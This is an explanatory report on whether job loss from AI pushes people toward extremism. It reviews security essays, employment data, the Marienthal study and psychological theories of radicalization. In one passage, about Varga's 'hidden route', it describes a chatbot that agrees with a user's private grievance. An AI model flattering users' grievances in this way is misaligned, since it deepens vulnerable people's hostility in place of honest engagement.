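# Economic displacement, identity-seeking and the risk of AI-amplified radical mobilization

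## The claim, its terms and the scale of AI job loss so far

Radicalization is the process by which people come to hold extreme views, or to act illegally or violently for them. Economists, political scientists and terrorism researchers have long disputed how much economic hardship contributes to it. Since ChatGPT brought generative AI (software that writes text or makes images and speech on request) to a mass public in late 2022, writers on security have extended the dispute to AI. They claim that losing work or standing to automation makes some people more open to extremist groups, and that generative AI helps those groups, or extreme ideas in general, reach such people more effectively.

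The claim is easier to test in pieces. Laid out as a chain, it has five links:

1. Displacement: someone loses a job, or the prospect of one, because a machine, an AI system or an import now does the work.
2. Loss of status or certainty: that person falls in standing, expects to fall, or no longer knows who they are and how they should live.
3. Search: the person looks for a group that can give back what they lost.
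4. Contact: the group or idea they find is an extremist one.
5. Action: they join, pay, recruit or attack.

In this chain, AI causes the job loss at the first link and is the channel through which the group or the idea reaches the person at the third and fourth links.

Most people drop out at each step from displacement to violence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one displaced person in five loses enough standing to look for a new group, one in twenty of those takes to an extremist one, and one in a hundred of those carries out an attack. Out of 100,000 displaced people, ten attack. Even ten overstates the effect of displacement, because some of them would have attacked anyway. If eight of the same 100,000 people would have attacked even in secure jobs, displacement accounts for two attackers. The claim is about those two, so a list of attackers who had lost their jobs cannot establish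 it.

For the second link, researchers usually measure subjective social status, meaning where people place themselves in society, often by choosing a rung on a drawing of a ladder. This status can fall while income stays the same. People who expect to lose status, even if they haven't yet, feel what researchers call status threat.

### Who makes the claim

Two essays from the spring of 2026 describe almost the whole chain from job loss to radicalization. The more pointed one is *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, published in HSToday, a homeland security trade publication. Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence agent and police officer, builds it around an imagined 23-year-old with a business degree, $47,000 of student debt and more than two hundred job applications behind him. The entry-level jobs he planned on have gone to AI systems. Varga attributes the risk to relative deprivation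 rather than poverty, and defines it as the gap between what people were led to expect and what they get. (The usual definition adds a comparison, the sense that oneself or one's group gets less than it deserves next to others.) Varga sees two routes to radicalization. On the visible one, the young man finds online communities that oppose AI and turns his anger on companies and executives. On the hidden one, he blames whomever he was already inclined to blame, such as immigrants or the government, and discusses the grievance privately with a chatbot that tends to agree with him.

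Varga's main real-world case, the attack on the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman on April 10, 2026, fits the chain badly. Varga says the 20-year-old suspect carried a manifesto predicting humanity's extinction, and nothing in the essay connects the suspect to a lost job. If Varga's description is right, a grievance about AI led to link 5 without link 1.

In *The Grievance Economy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Frederick Gregory, a neurobiologist who spent twelve years at the Army Research Laboratory, and a co-author with a background in psychological operations argue that a lost job takes away income, status, routine and belonging at once. Social media feeds, they say, then offer the unpredictable small rewards a lonely person craves. By their summary of the scholarship, the risk of radicalization rises sharply when four conditions meet: grievance or isolation, a story that names enemies,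 distrust of legal institutions, and digital platforms that speed up emotional content. They think the United States already produces the first three at scale and that AI is now mass-producing the fourth.

Two of their arguments are questionable. They offer China's "lying flat" movement as a preview, but it began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and consists of young people withdrawing from work and public life, which suggests apathy more than mobilization. They also grant that feeds may radicalize people or that radical people may seek out feeds that agree with them, but set the question aside because the difference "does not matter" for managing risk. The difference matters a great deal for a causal claim, because if people who are already radical choose the feeds, changing the feeds will do little.

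All of these authors have a stake in the subject. Varga founded Risk Analytics International and designed its product CATDAMS, which monitors conversations between people and AI systems for harmful behavior. To address his hidden route, he recommends analyzing whole chatbot sessions for signs of escalation, which is close to the platform's purpose. Gregory runs a consultancy on AI readiness, and his co-author has worked on tools that detect influence operations, but their recommendations (a union say over automation, better feeds, disclosure by company boards) would not obviously bring either of them business. There are also more academic versions of the claim, including a framework by Jonas Kunst and colleagues, which is covered under "AI in extremist recruitment and in private chatbot use".

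### Extreme opinions and extreme acts

J. M. Berger, who studies extremist movements, defined extremism in a 2018 book as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. An extremist group identity is then a sense of self based on membership in a group that holds this belief. The definition excludes much that people call extreme in argument, such as voting for a radical-right party (a nativist, anti-establishment party that competes in elections) or campaigning to shut down AI laboratories, both of which are lawful. Varga himself writes that anti-AI activism should not count as extremism.

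The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko go further and separate what people think from what they do, using two pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about a cause. Above them are sympathizers, who share its aims, then people who justify violence for it, and at the tip the few who feel a personal duty to commit that violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law for the cause, up to terrorists. A person's level on one pyramid does not determine their level on the other, and people can skip levels on either. For example, someone can join a violent group because a brother did and adopt the ideology afterwards.

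A laid-off illustrator risks nothing by telling a pollster that attacks on AI companies are justified. To carry out an attack, she would have to risk prison, her family and perhaps her life, and overcome the ordinary revulsion at hurting somebody. If the attack helped the cause, everyone who agrees with her would benefit, including those who stayed at home, so each of them is better off leaving it to someone else. The rare person who does attack is often moved by something besides a stronger opinion, such as a friend who is already involved, a personal humiliation, or a group whose respect they would lose by holding back. If, for illustration, 200,000 people in a country shared the illustrator's view and twenty of them attacked someone over a decade, 99.99% of those who justified violence would not have committed any. A study showing that displacement changes people's opinions therefore reaches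 the fourth link at most.

### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

Payroll records give the closest look at the first link. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It found no economy-wide job loss. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

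Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths rose by about 10%. Employment of the younger group in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths, compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier.

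The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The rate at which exposed young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for their less exposed peers. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. This evidence suggests that any effect of AI on jobs so far has mostly been to keep people from being hired, rather than to put them out of work.

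Whether AI is the cause remains open, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The main reason for doubt is that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. With further controls for interest rates and remote work it is 8, and the margin of error includes zero. Something other than AI may have been hurting young graduates. Or AI may hurt them precisely because it replaces the kind of knowledge a degree supplies, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The better evidence for AI is that young workers' employment falls in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI and holds up where they mostly use it as an aid. Interest rates would not obviously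 produce that pattern.

The main rival explanation is remote work. Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate, according to The Daily Upside, that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, because managers find it hard to train newcomers at a distance. Analysts at Employ America say recent graduates' employment advantage began to erode in the 2010s. The payroll data weaken some of these objections. Controlling for remote work alone narrows the 18-point gap only to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that exposed occupations gained ground during the pandemic and had lost those gains by November 2022, so the decline since then has taken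 them below their pre-pandemic level.

Studies of unemployment find much less effect from AI. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market and, they argue, workplace AI might for the first time have been common enough to have a measurable effect. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but are not searching for one, raised the rate by nearly two points, but they still found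 no significant increase for 2026.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because a graduate who would have become a junior programmer and now manages a café is missing from the payroll study's exposed occupations but is not unemployed. The New York Fed's figures for graduates aged 22 to 27, which FingerLakes1.com covered in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), put unemployment at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest in more than a year, down from 5.6% in March 2026 but above the 3.6% of March 2019. Underemployment, which covers graduates in jobs that do not usually require a degree, was 42.5%. But *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes only a slight rise in that share over three years. Either few graduates have moved down into such jobs, or many of those who missed one graduate job found another that is less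 exposed to AI.

Employers themselves give AI a larger role in job losses. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026 employers announced 692,510 cuts, down 41% from the year before (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 142,393 of those, or 21%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. In the same months of 2025 they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of the total (BenefitsPRO, 2025). In November 2026 alone AI's share reached 28%, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports the firm's remark that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI alongside technology companies.

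These figures count announced job cuts, so they don't show how many people AI has put out of work. Some of the cuts are planned over several years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also choose what reason to give for the cuts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, thinks AI has been a convenient scapegoat for firms that wanted to shrink anyway. The monthly figures can also change sharply. November's AI count was more than sixteen times October's, probably because of a few large companies' announcements.

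In the summer of 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, in a survey for Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. About 3% said yes, and about 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement they connected with AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3% is fewer than forty people, but scaled up to some 160 million American workers it comes to nearly five million, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that employers have blamed on AI since Challenger began counting them in 2023. Workers may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and many layoffs are never publicly announced, so the true number could be far from either figure.

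### Forecasts and fears

Both essays rest more on forecasts than on these measurements. Gregory and his co-author cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI and that roughly half of those face lower demand or elimination. They call the people in them "the population primed to enter these exact conditions". Exposure describes tasks, however, and the payroll study's most exposed fifth of occupations had more workers in June 2026 than in November 2022. Varga repeats a 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Altman has since said that he had expected more displacement by now, and Fairlie and Wu cite his remark alongside Amodei's.

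The forecasts could still come true. The payroll gap has widened steadily and businesses have only recently begun to use AI widely, so 2027 could be worse than the mild figures for 2026 suggest. But the claim that displacement is already radicalizing people depends on displacement that has already happened, and there has not been much.

People can fear losing work to AI even without layoffs. Many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work, whatever economists conclude about the cause. A student who expects AI to make her degree worthless can feel status threat even while graduate unemployment is falling. If expectation alone can set off the second link, the small scale of job loss so far matters less, and forecasts of job loss become part of the cause. But the best evidence on the later links would then apply less directly, because it comes from towns that lost factories.

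### A different kind of displaced worker

Imports and industrial robots mostly hit factory workers, many of them in midlife and settled in one place. The people missing from the payroll data are in their early twenties and were about to enter customer service, software or other office work. Calling them "educated" is only roughly accurate. EPI found that young graduates work in exposed occupations more often than the workforce as a whole, and the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* identifies the youngest holders of advanced degrees as the group whose unemployment has risen most since early 2022, though federal hiring freezes and delayed science grants may explain that rise better than AI does. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues see a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, and unemployment has also risen among young people without one. Calling the group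 urban is an inference from its occupations, since software and finance jobs cluster in large cities.

Sex may matter more than schooling when comparing exposed workers with past attackers. Women are on average more exposed to AI at work than men, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, but men commit most political violence. A count of exposed young workers therefore overstates how many resemble those attackers.

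The main difference is that these people were never established in the work they have lost. A steelworker whose mill closes loses his trade, wage and colleagues on a known date, along with everyone else at the mill. A graduate whom nobody hires loses a career she had only been promised, alone, over months of unanswered applications, and she seldom learns whether AI was a reason. That uncertainty matters for whom she blames, a problem that terrorism researchers call the accountability gap and that "Whom displaced people blame, from immigrants to AI companies" discusses. She is also young enough to try something else, which a fifty-year-old steelworker often was not.

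## How lost work can lead to a search for a new group

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied unemployment from the 1930s to the 1980s, listed five things a job provides besides a wage: a daily schedule, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a standing that others recognize, and a reason to be active. Most people also picture themselves in ten years' time, usually doing some kind of work. Someone who loses a job, or never gets the one she trained for, loses several of these things at once, and unemployment benefits replace none of them.

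The third link in the chain is the claim that some people who lose work, or never find it, look for a group that will give them what work did or would have provided. They may instead stay at home and look for nothing, and the classic study of unemployment mostly supports that outcome.

### Marienthal and the case for resignation

The mill in Marienthal, a village of textile workers about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, closed at the start of the Depression. When researchers arrived at the end of 1931, about three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment payments, and only one in five had a member in regular work. According to Marcus, in *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer had suggested studying the village to settle an argument over whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary. The team stayed for months. It gathered records on 478 families, along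 with life histories, meal diaries and hour-by-hour time sheets (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

Their answer was closer to apathy. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal* (1933), classed 70% of the families as resigned, meaning that they kept the house in order and looked after the children but had cut their wants to the bare necessities and no longer made plans. Another 23% were "unbroken", still hopeful and looking for work. The remaining 7% had collapsed into despair or neglect. One man in despair had written 130 job applications in his first year out of work and received no reply. Unlike Varga's imagined graduate, who goes online with his two hundred applications and finds an enemy, he hardly left the house. He spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating, and hoped that everything would collapse.

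People who lost their work also did less with their free time. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and the German nationalist athletic club lost half, although both had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. The organizations that held steady or grew mostly offered a financial benefit, such as a cycling club that arranged insurance and a society that covered the cost of cremation.

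The distress led to hardly any revolt. Parties fought the 1932 provincial election fiercely in the rest of Austria, but in Marienthal the only damage was to a few posters, and the Social Democrats took 79% of the vote, compared with 80% in 1929. Petty hostility did increase. Anonymous letters accusing neighbors of working while on relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 turned out to be unfounded.

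The finding is more believable because it disappointed the researchers. Clavey (2021), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, traces the study to interwar Austrian Marxism, and Marxists at the time expected mass unemployment to lead to revolution.

Evidence from the United States is consistent with this. In 1933, when about a third of the workforce was unemployed, organizations of the unemployed stopped evictions and won higher relief payments, but they had an active core of perhaps 100,000 people, fewer than 1% of the jobless. The sociologists Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard studied more than 45 years of data on people who left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. They found that people who lost a job in their prime earning years were less likely to take part in social groups for long afterwards. Lower income and low spirits explained very little of the difference. Participation did not decline among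 people who lost a job close to retirement.

Marienthal does not settle the question, for several reasons. Sixty people had emigrated before or during the study, 47 of them under forty, and Jahoda and colleagues thought they were probably the most energetic. Lazarsfeld admitted in 1971 that the team had never stated its sampling procedures and probably never had very good ones. Almost everyone in the village was in the same position, so residents had few prosperous neighbors to resent.

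The team also learned least about young people, the group that matters most for a claim about AI. Marienthal had about 130 residents aged 14 to 21, and the researchers could make contact with only a few. They announced an essay competition on "How I see my future", with a pair of trousers as the prize, and fifteen people entered. The five apprentices described careers in their trades. The other ten hoped for socialism or world revolution and wrote nothing about their own futures. One unemployed man of 25 expected capitalism to collapse soon and said his greatest joy would be to help build what came next. Ten essays are weak evidence, but their writers described a political cause where they might have described a personal plan. These hopes had not led many of the young unemployed to join an organization. Only seven of the 37 members of the local Young Socialist branch were out of work, and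 one of its officers gave up politics when he lost his job.

### Self-doubt and the appeal of strict groups

Psychologists have three main explanations for why such a cause might attract someone who has lost work. The first is uncertainty-identity theory, which Michael Hogg of Claremont Graduate University began developing around 2000 and later applied to extremism (Hogg, 2014).

The process starts with identity uncertainty, meaning doubt about who one is and how one should live. Hogg argues that people tolerate a good deal of doubt about things that do not concern them, but try to get rid of doubt about themselves because it makes it hard to plan or to predict how others will treat them. He gives redundancy as one example of a trigger in an account of his early research from the University of Queensland (2006).

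Joining a group is one way to get rid of the doubt. Members share a rough picture of what "we" think and do and how "we" differ from everyone else, which psychologists call the group's prototype. Once a woman counts herself a member, the picture applies to her too. She has opinions to hold and people to spend Saturday with, and the other members confirm her new identity each time they treat her as one of them.

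Groups give people the clearest identity when they have firm boundaries, a definite structure, shared goals and members who mix with one another and expect to share the same fate. Hogg calls such a group "entitative", meaning roughly that it seems like a single thing instead of a loose collection of people. Extremist groups fit this description very well, since they forbid dissent, follow a strong leader and have an ideology with an answer to everything. The theory therefore predicts that people with strong self-doubt will be drawn to groups they would normally find stifling. In one experiment Hogg describes, employees ordinarily preferred the less autocratic of two leaders, but those who felt uncertain about themselves preferred the more autocratic one.

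The best-known test of whether uncertainty leads to extremism is "The Solace of Radicalism" (2010), by Hogg, Christie Meehan and Jayne Farquharson. According to Scientific American, the researchers raised self-doubt in students by having them list several things they felt uncertain about, then asked which responses to a rise in tuition fees they supported, from meetings and leaflets to rallies and a campus blockade. Students usually prefer the moderate options, but those who felt uncertain showed no such preference. They also identified more strongly with a radical student group. The correlation between uncertainty and identification was about .22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study had only 82 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about .42. Supporting a campus blockade is also far from supporting violence.

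The average effect is still small in later tests. Across 35 samples with 4,657 participants, the average correlation between uncertainty and identifying with a group is .08, and the margin of error includes zero. That average combines different kinds of doubt. When researchers directly raised or measured doubt about the self, as in the tuition experiment, the average correlation is .14, so doubt accounts for about 2% of the differences in how strongly people identify with a group. When they created doubt indirectly, for instance by having people guess the number of objects in a crowded picture, it is .23.

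Larger samples also gave weaker correlations. Among the 21 samples that tested self-doubt directly, the eight with fewer than 100 participants all gave positive correlations, from .12 to .51, while the six with more than 150 ranged from −.15 to .09. Publication bias may explain this, since small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect, but the standard statistical check for such bias was not significant. In some of the larger studies the group was also vague, and the theory predicts that uncertain people will not cling to a vague group.

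That prediction is relevant to people who lose their work. In studies where people were unsure what their own group stood for, uncertainty and identification with the group had a correlation of −.26, so more uncertain people tended to identify with it less. A translator or junior programmer who can no longer say what her occupation is for may drift away from her profession, and from its union or association, just when she most wants to belong somewhere. This is an inference from the theory, since the studies dealt with other kinds of groups.

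The experiments most relevant to extremism test whether uncertain people prefer strict groups to loose ones. Several support this idea, but these experiments are the rarest, and there are too few to pool. Hogg also cites a study of Palestinian Muslims and Israeli Jews conducted outside the laboratory. Self-doubt was associated with support for suicide bombing among the Palestinians and for aggressive military action among the Israelis. Both associations were stronger in people whose nationality was central to their sense of who they were. Doubt may therefore push people further into an identity they already hold instead of leading them to look for a new one.

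Resources also affect how people respond to their doubt. In a later article, Hogg argues that people who feel able to resolve it may enjoy the challenge, while those who lack the money, contacts or confidence to do so experience it as a threat, and that it is the sense of threat that leads toward extremism and autocratic leaders. A programmer with two years of savings could therefore react quite differently to the same layoff than one with none.

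### The wish to matter

A machinist whose plant closes may still be sure of who he is but find that nobody needs a machinist. His problem is closer to the one that significance quest theory describes. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues assume that everybody needs to matter in the eyes of people whose values they share. They call the search for that feeling the quest for significance.

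*From Oppression to Violence* summarizes three kinds of event that can set off a search for significance: a loss of significance, such as a humiliation; the threat of such a loss; and a chance to gain a great deal of significance, for example by becoming a hero. The threat alone is enough, so the theory also covers people who still have work but feel their status is threatened because they expect AI to take it.

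Kruglanski's group combines this need with two other elements, a narrative and a network, in its 3N model. The narrative is a story about a cause and what people can do for it to earn respect. The network is the people who believe the story and give that respect. If violence earns honor in that story, and the people around a man believe it, he may become willing to commit violence. With a different story and different friends, the same man might volunteer as a firefighter or devote himself to a church.

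Researchers have tested significance quest theory more widely than Hogg's, with mixed results. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a systematic review, covered 84 studies, in which 74 findings confirmed a prediction and 29 went against one. The link between losing significance and holding extreme views was inconsistent, while the link between wanting significance and holding such views was more consistent. Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *Significance Quest*, pooled 42 studies and found a similar ordering. Violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and with network, and weakly with need.

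This ordering weakens the case for a causal chain that begins with job loss. Losing a job is a loss of significance, the part of the model with the weakest evidence. The quest for significance is strongly associated with extreme views, but many studies measure both in the same questionnaire, so it is hard to tell which came first. People already committed to a cause will probably tell a researcher that they want their lives to count.

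*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024), the largest synthesis, shows the same pattern. It combined 248 correlations from 75 samples, with 30,082 participants, covering the needs to belong, to think well of oneself, to have others' respect and to find meaning or certainty. The overall correlation with extremism was .02, which is close to zero. Researchers often lump together how well these needs are met and how strongly people desire them, but the correlations differed when the two were separated. How well needs were met had a correlation of −.09 with extremism, so people with unmet needs were slightly more extreme. Strength of desire had a correlation of .21. Unmet needs explain less than 1% of the differences in extremism, and desire explains about 4%. People who had less respect from others, and people who wanted more of it, were both more extreme.

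Both numbers are averages over very different studies. Wood and Hales calculate that the true correlation with desire could lie between −.25 and .59, depending on the population, so in some groups people who want more respect or belonging may be less extreme. Only three studies clearly measured far-right extremism, although most of the worry about displaced workers in Western countries concerns the far right.

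Another weakness is how researchers measure extremism. Of the 248 correlations that Wood and Hales collected, only two were based on behavior. The rest were based on what people said they intended or would be willing to do (118), attitudes (80), support for a group or interest in joining it (30), and approval of others' actions (18). The participants' average age was 26, and 218 of the correlations came from people with no extremist background, such as college students.

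Thomas, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,427 supporters of climate action three times over a year. Moral conviction, anger and identification with the group predicted who intended to take part in lawful activism, but intentions to take radical action had different predictors.

Some studies include people who acted on radical intentions. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review of risk factors, describes a group of studies whose participants included jailed militants in Sri Lanka and the Philippines. Feeling insignificant made people more uncertain and more eager for definite answers, which contributed to their radicalization. This connects Kruglanski's account, which starts with lost significance, to Hogg's, which starts with uncertainty. In *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski examined 1,496 Americans who had committed ideological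 crimes. "From radical votes to extremist violence" discusses their findings on economic loss.

Experiments in this literature could not take away anyone's job, so they usually had participants write about their doubts for a few minutes or staged a rejection by strangers, then gave them a questionnaire soon after. A real layoff is far worse and lasts far longer, so the laboratory results may understate its effect. They may also overstate it, because people who lose a job have time to find another, get used to the loss or give up. Published effects also tend to shrink when studies are repeated. When researchers repeated a large set of studies from the social and behavioral sciences, the typical correlation fell from .25 to .10.

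### Comparison and resentment

Relative deprivation theory, the oldest of the three, began with surveys of American soldiers during the Second World War. Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues found that military policemen, who were seldom promoted, were happier with the promotion system than airmen, who were promoted often. An airman who had not been promoted could see many others who had.

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman made the idea precise in 1966. A person is relatively deprived of something when four conditions hold:

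1. He does not have it.
2. He sees that someone else has it.
3. He wants it.
4. He thinks it feasible that he should have it.

Runciman allowed the "someone else" in the second condition to be the same person in the past or in a future he had expected. A displaced machinist can compare himself with who he was at forty, and a graduate nobody hires can compare herself with the junior analyst she reasonably expected to be by now. Varga's version of relative deprivation therefore fits Runciman's definition even without any comparison with other people.

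Runciman also distinguished between deprivation people feel on their own account and deprivation they feel on behalf of their group. People who think "I have done worse than I deserve" tend to react individually, with stress, drink, retraining or perhaps petty crime, while those who think "people like us get less than we deserve" may protest or join a movement. In both cases, the comparison changes behavior only if it leads people to judge their situation unfair and that judgment makes them angry.

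In 2012 Heather Smith, Thomas Pettigrew and colleagues pooled 210 studies of relative deprivation with 186,073 respondents. They noted that earlier results had often been weak and inconsistent, which they attributed partly to how studies measured deprivation. Relationships were stronger when researchers asked whether people felt angry or resentful about being worse off, not just whether they noticed it. They were also stronger when studies used individual grievance to predict individual outcomes and group grievance to predict collective ones. Much of the evidence concerned health, deviance and lawful protest, so it is more useful for understanding who gets angry than who joins an extremist group.

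Shared grievances seem to matter more for extremism than personal ones. *Understanding Changes in Violent Extremist Attitudes During the Transition to Early Adulthood* lists job loss among the strains that can push people toward crime, but it draws on an account in which violent extremism is most likely to follow strains that a whole group suffers, such as war or discrimination. *Individual Differences in Personality Moderate the Effects of Perceived Group Deprivation*, a nationally representative British survey, found that the effect of feeling that one's group is deprived also depended on personality.

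Under this theory, job loss therefore has political effects only when people see it as a wrong done to their group. Workers laid off when a mill closes come to see it that way almost without prompting, because they lose their jobs together. A graduate who can't find work would first have to learn that others are in the same position and decide that they have been wronged as a group. By this account, an online community that tells her so could change her politics more than the rejections did.

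### Which group attracts a laid-off worker

All three theories imply that losing work can make a new group attractive, but they predict different groups. The table applies each theory to a man who has just lost his job. Its last column is an inference, because the theories were developed to explain why people join groups and explain much less about why people stay away.

| Theory | What the layoff has to do to him | Group that should attract him | Would an ordinary group serve as well? | When he would withdraw instead |
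|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-identity | Leave him unsure who he is | One with clear rules, firm boundaries and a definite leader | Yes, if its identity is clear and it accepts him | When no group he wants will have him |
| Significance quest | Make him feel that he no longer counts | One whose members respect him for serving a cause | Yes, if people he looks up to honor what it does | When nobody offers him a way to count |
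| Relative deprivation | Convince him that people like him are getting less than they deserve | One that fights on behalf of people like him | A union would; a choir would not | When he stops wanting the job or thinking he could have it |

A strict religious congregation should meet the need for a clear identity that Hogg describes, and probably Kruglanski's need to matter, but it does nothing about the unfairness that angers Runciman's worker. A union addresses all three reasonably well if it has clear aims, respects members who are out of work and has someone to bargain with. Many unions do poorly with people who are out of work, because workers who lose their jobs often lose their membership too, and graduates who were never hired were never members.

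Hogg doubts that extremist groups are the only option for people who are unsure of who they are. These groups tend to repel people who value independence and variety, at least until their uncertainty becomes severe and lasting. They are also hard to join. If a group with strict entry tests never confirms newcomers as members, their uncertainty persists, and they may turn to a more welcoming group, which may or may not be less extreme. Hogg suggests that moderate groups could protect people, but in 2014 he cited only one study in support, with caveats.

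He also thinks that people with several separate identities are less vulnerable than people with a single one. A man whose workmates, union and football team all came from the same factory would then be at particular risk. The young people missing from exposed occupations in the payroll data have a different problem, because many have not yet formed adult identities outside education. If Brand and Burgard's results hold for today's workers, losing a job in mid-career also reduces membership in the ordinary groups that might have competed with an extremist one.

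People may try to regain a sense of significance without joining a group. *Means substitutability in personal significance restoration* tests whether people who feel insignificant at work become obsessive and intrusive toward their romantic partners, and whether people who feel insignificant in love go to extremes at work. If people do compensate in this way, some of the damage from lost work will appear at home rather than in politics.

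### Why some people withdraw

Marienthal remains the hardest case for the three theories to explain. Its people had lost income, occupation and standing, so under each theory many of them should have been looking for a group to join.

Runciman's third and fourth conditions suggest why they were not. People who have stopped wanting a thing, or stopped thinking they could have it, are no longer relatively deprived of it, however poor they are. The Marienthal researchers had schoolchildren write about what they wanted for Christmas and priced the wishes. The village's children asked for presents worth about 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 in neighboring villages. Many of the Marienthal children wrote in the conditional, about what they would have liked if their parents had work. This explanation also fits the gap that Wood and Hales found between going without and wanting. Resigned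 families had many unmet needs but had cut back their desires.

If that is right, the people most open to a new group would be those who have recently lost something and still expect to get it back. Long unemployment would make people less likely to join anything, and a recent layoff, or the prospect of one, might matter more than a fifth year without work. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in people who have lost jobs. If it holds, young graduates would be at greater risk than the resigned mill families, since most graduates still want the career they trained for and have good reason to think it possible.

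Resignation may also end when someone offers the unemployed something to do. Jahoda and colleagues noted that Marienthal had a newly founded Nazi branch, and they declined to predict whether it would upset the village's calm. In 1971, Lazarsfeld thought it quite probable that the early Hitler movement had succeeded partly because it took large numbers of unemployed men into barracks and kept them busy with paramilitary training. He thought this had kept their personalities intact, and that it hardly mattered whether they experienced it as personal relief or as a national awakening. He offered no data, and the idea cannot be tested on Marienthal, where the unemployed stayed in their own homes on the dole.

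Lazarsfeld believed that American work relief in the 1930s had met the same need harmlessly, by giving the unemployed tasks. Jahoda had come to a similar view much earlier. When she went back to Marienthal late in 1933, an authoritarian government was pressing the jobless into a labor service. She opposed that government on nearly everything, but she defended the labor service because she thought only work of some kind could counter the resignation she had seen.

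## What trade shocks did to votes and attitudes

Nobody can know how Marienthal would have voted if its mill had stayed open. To measure how job loss affects politics, researchers need to compare many places, some that lost jobs and some that didn't, where the reasons for the difference have little to do with politics. The rise of Chinese manufacturing comes close to making that comparison possible.

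China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Economists call this sudden import competition the China shock. It mainly affected industries such as textiles, which were concentrated in particular towns long before anyone expected Chinese competition. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) reports that in the American regions that competed most directly with China, the earnings of low-wage workers fell, children became more likely to live in poor single-parent households, and more working-age adults died "deaths of despair", mostly men who overdosed on drugs.

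### How economists measure a place's exposure

The standard measure combines what a place made before the shock with how fast imports of each product then grew:

exposure of a place = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs × the growth in imports of its goods)

Economists call this a shift-share measure because it multiplies local employment shares by national shifts in trade. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*, define import growth as the increase in an industry's imports from China divided by the size of the American market for its goods in 1991. Suppose 3% of a town's jobs are in furniture, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by 20% of the 1991 American furniture market. This adds 0.6 points to the town's exposure. If another 2% of its jobs are in toys, and toy imports grow by 30% of their market, toys add another 0.6,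 for a total of 1.2. A town with as many factory workers, all making aircraft parts, might score close to zero. Between 2002 and 2010, average exposure rose by 0.71 points across American commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that share a labor market.

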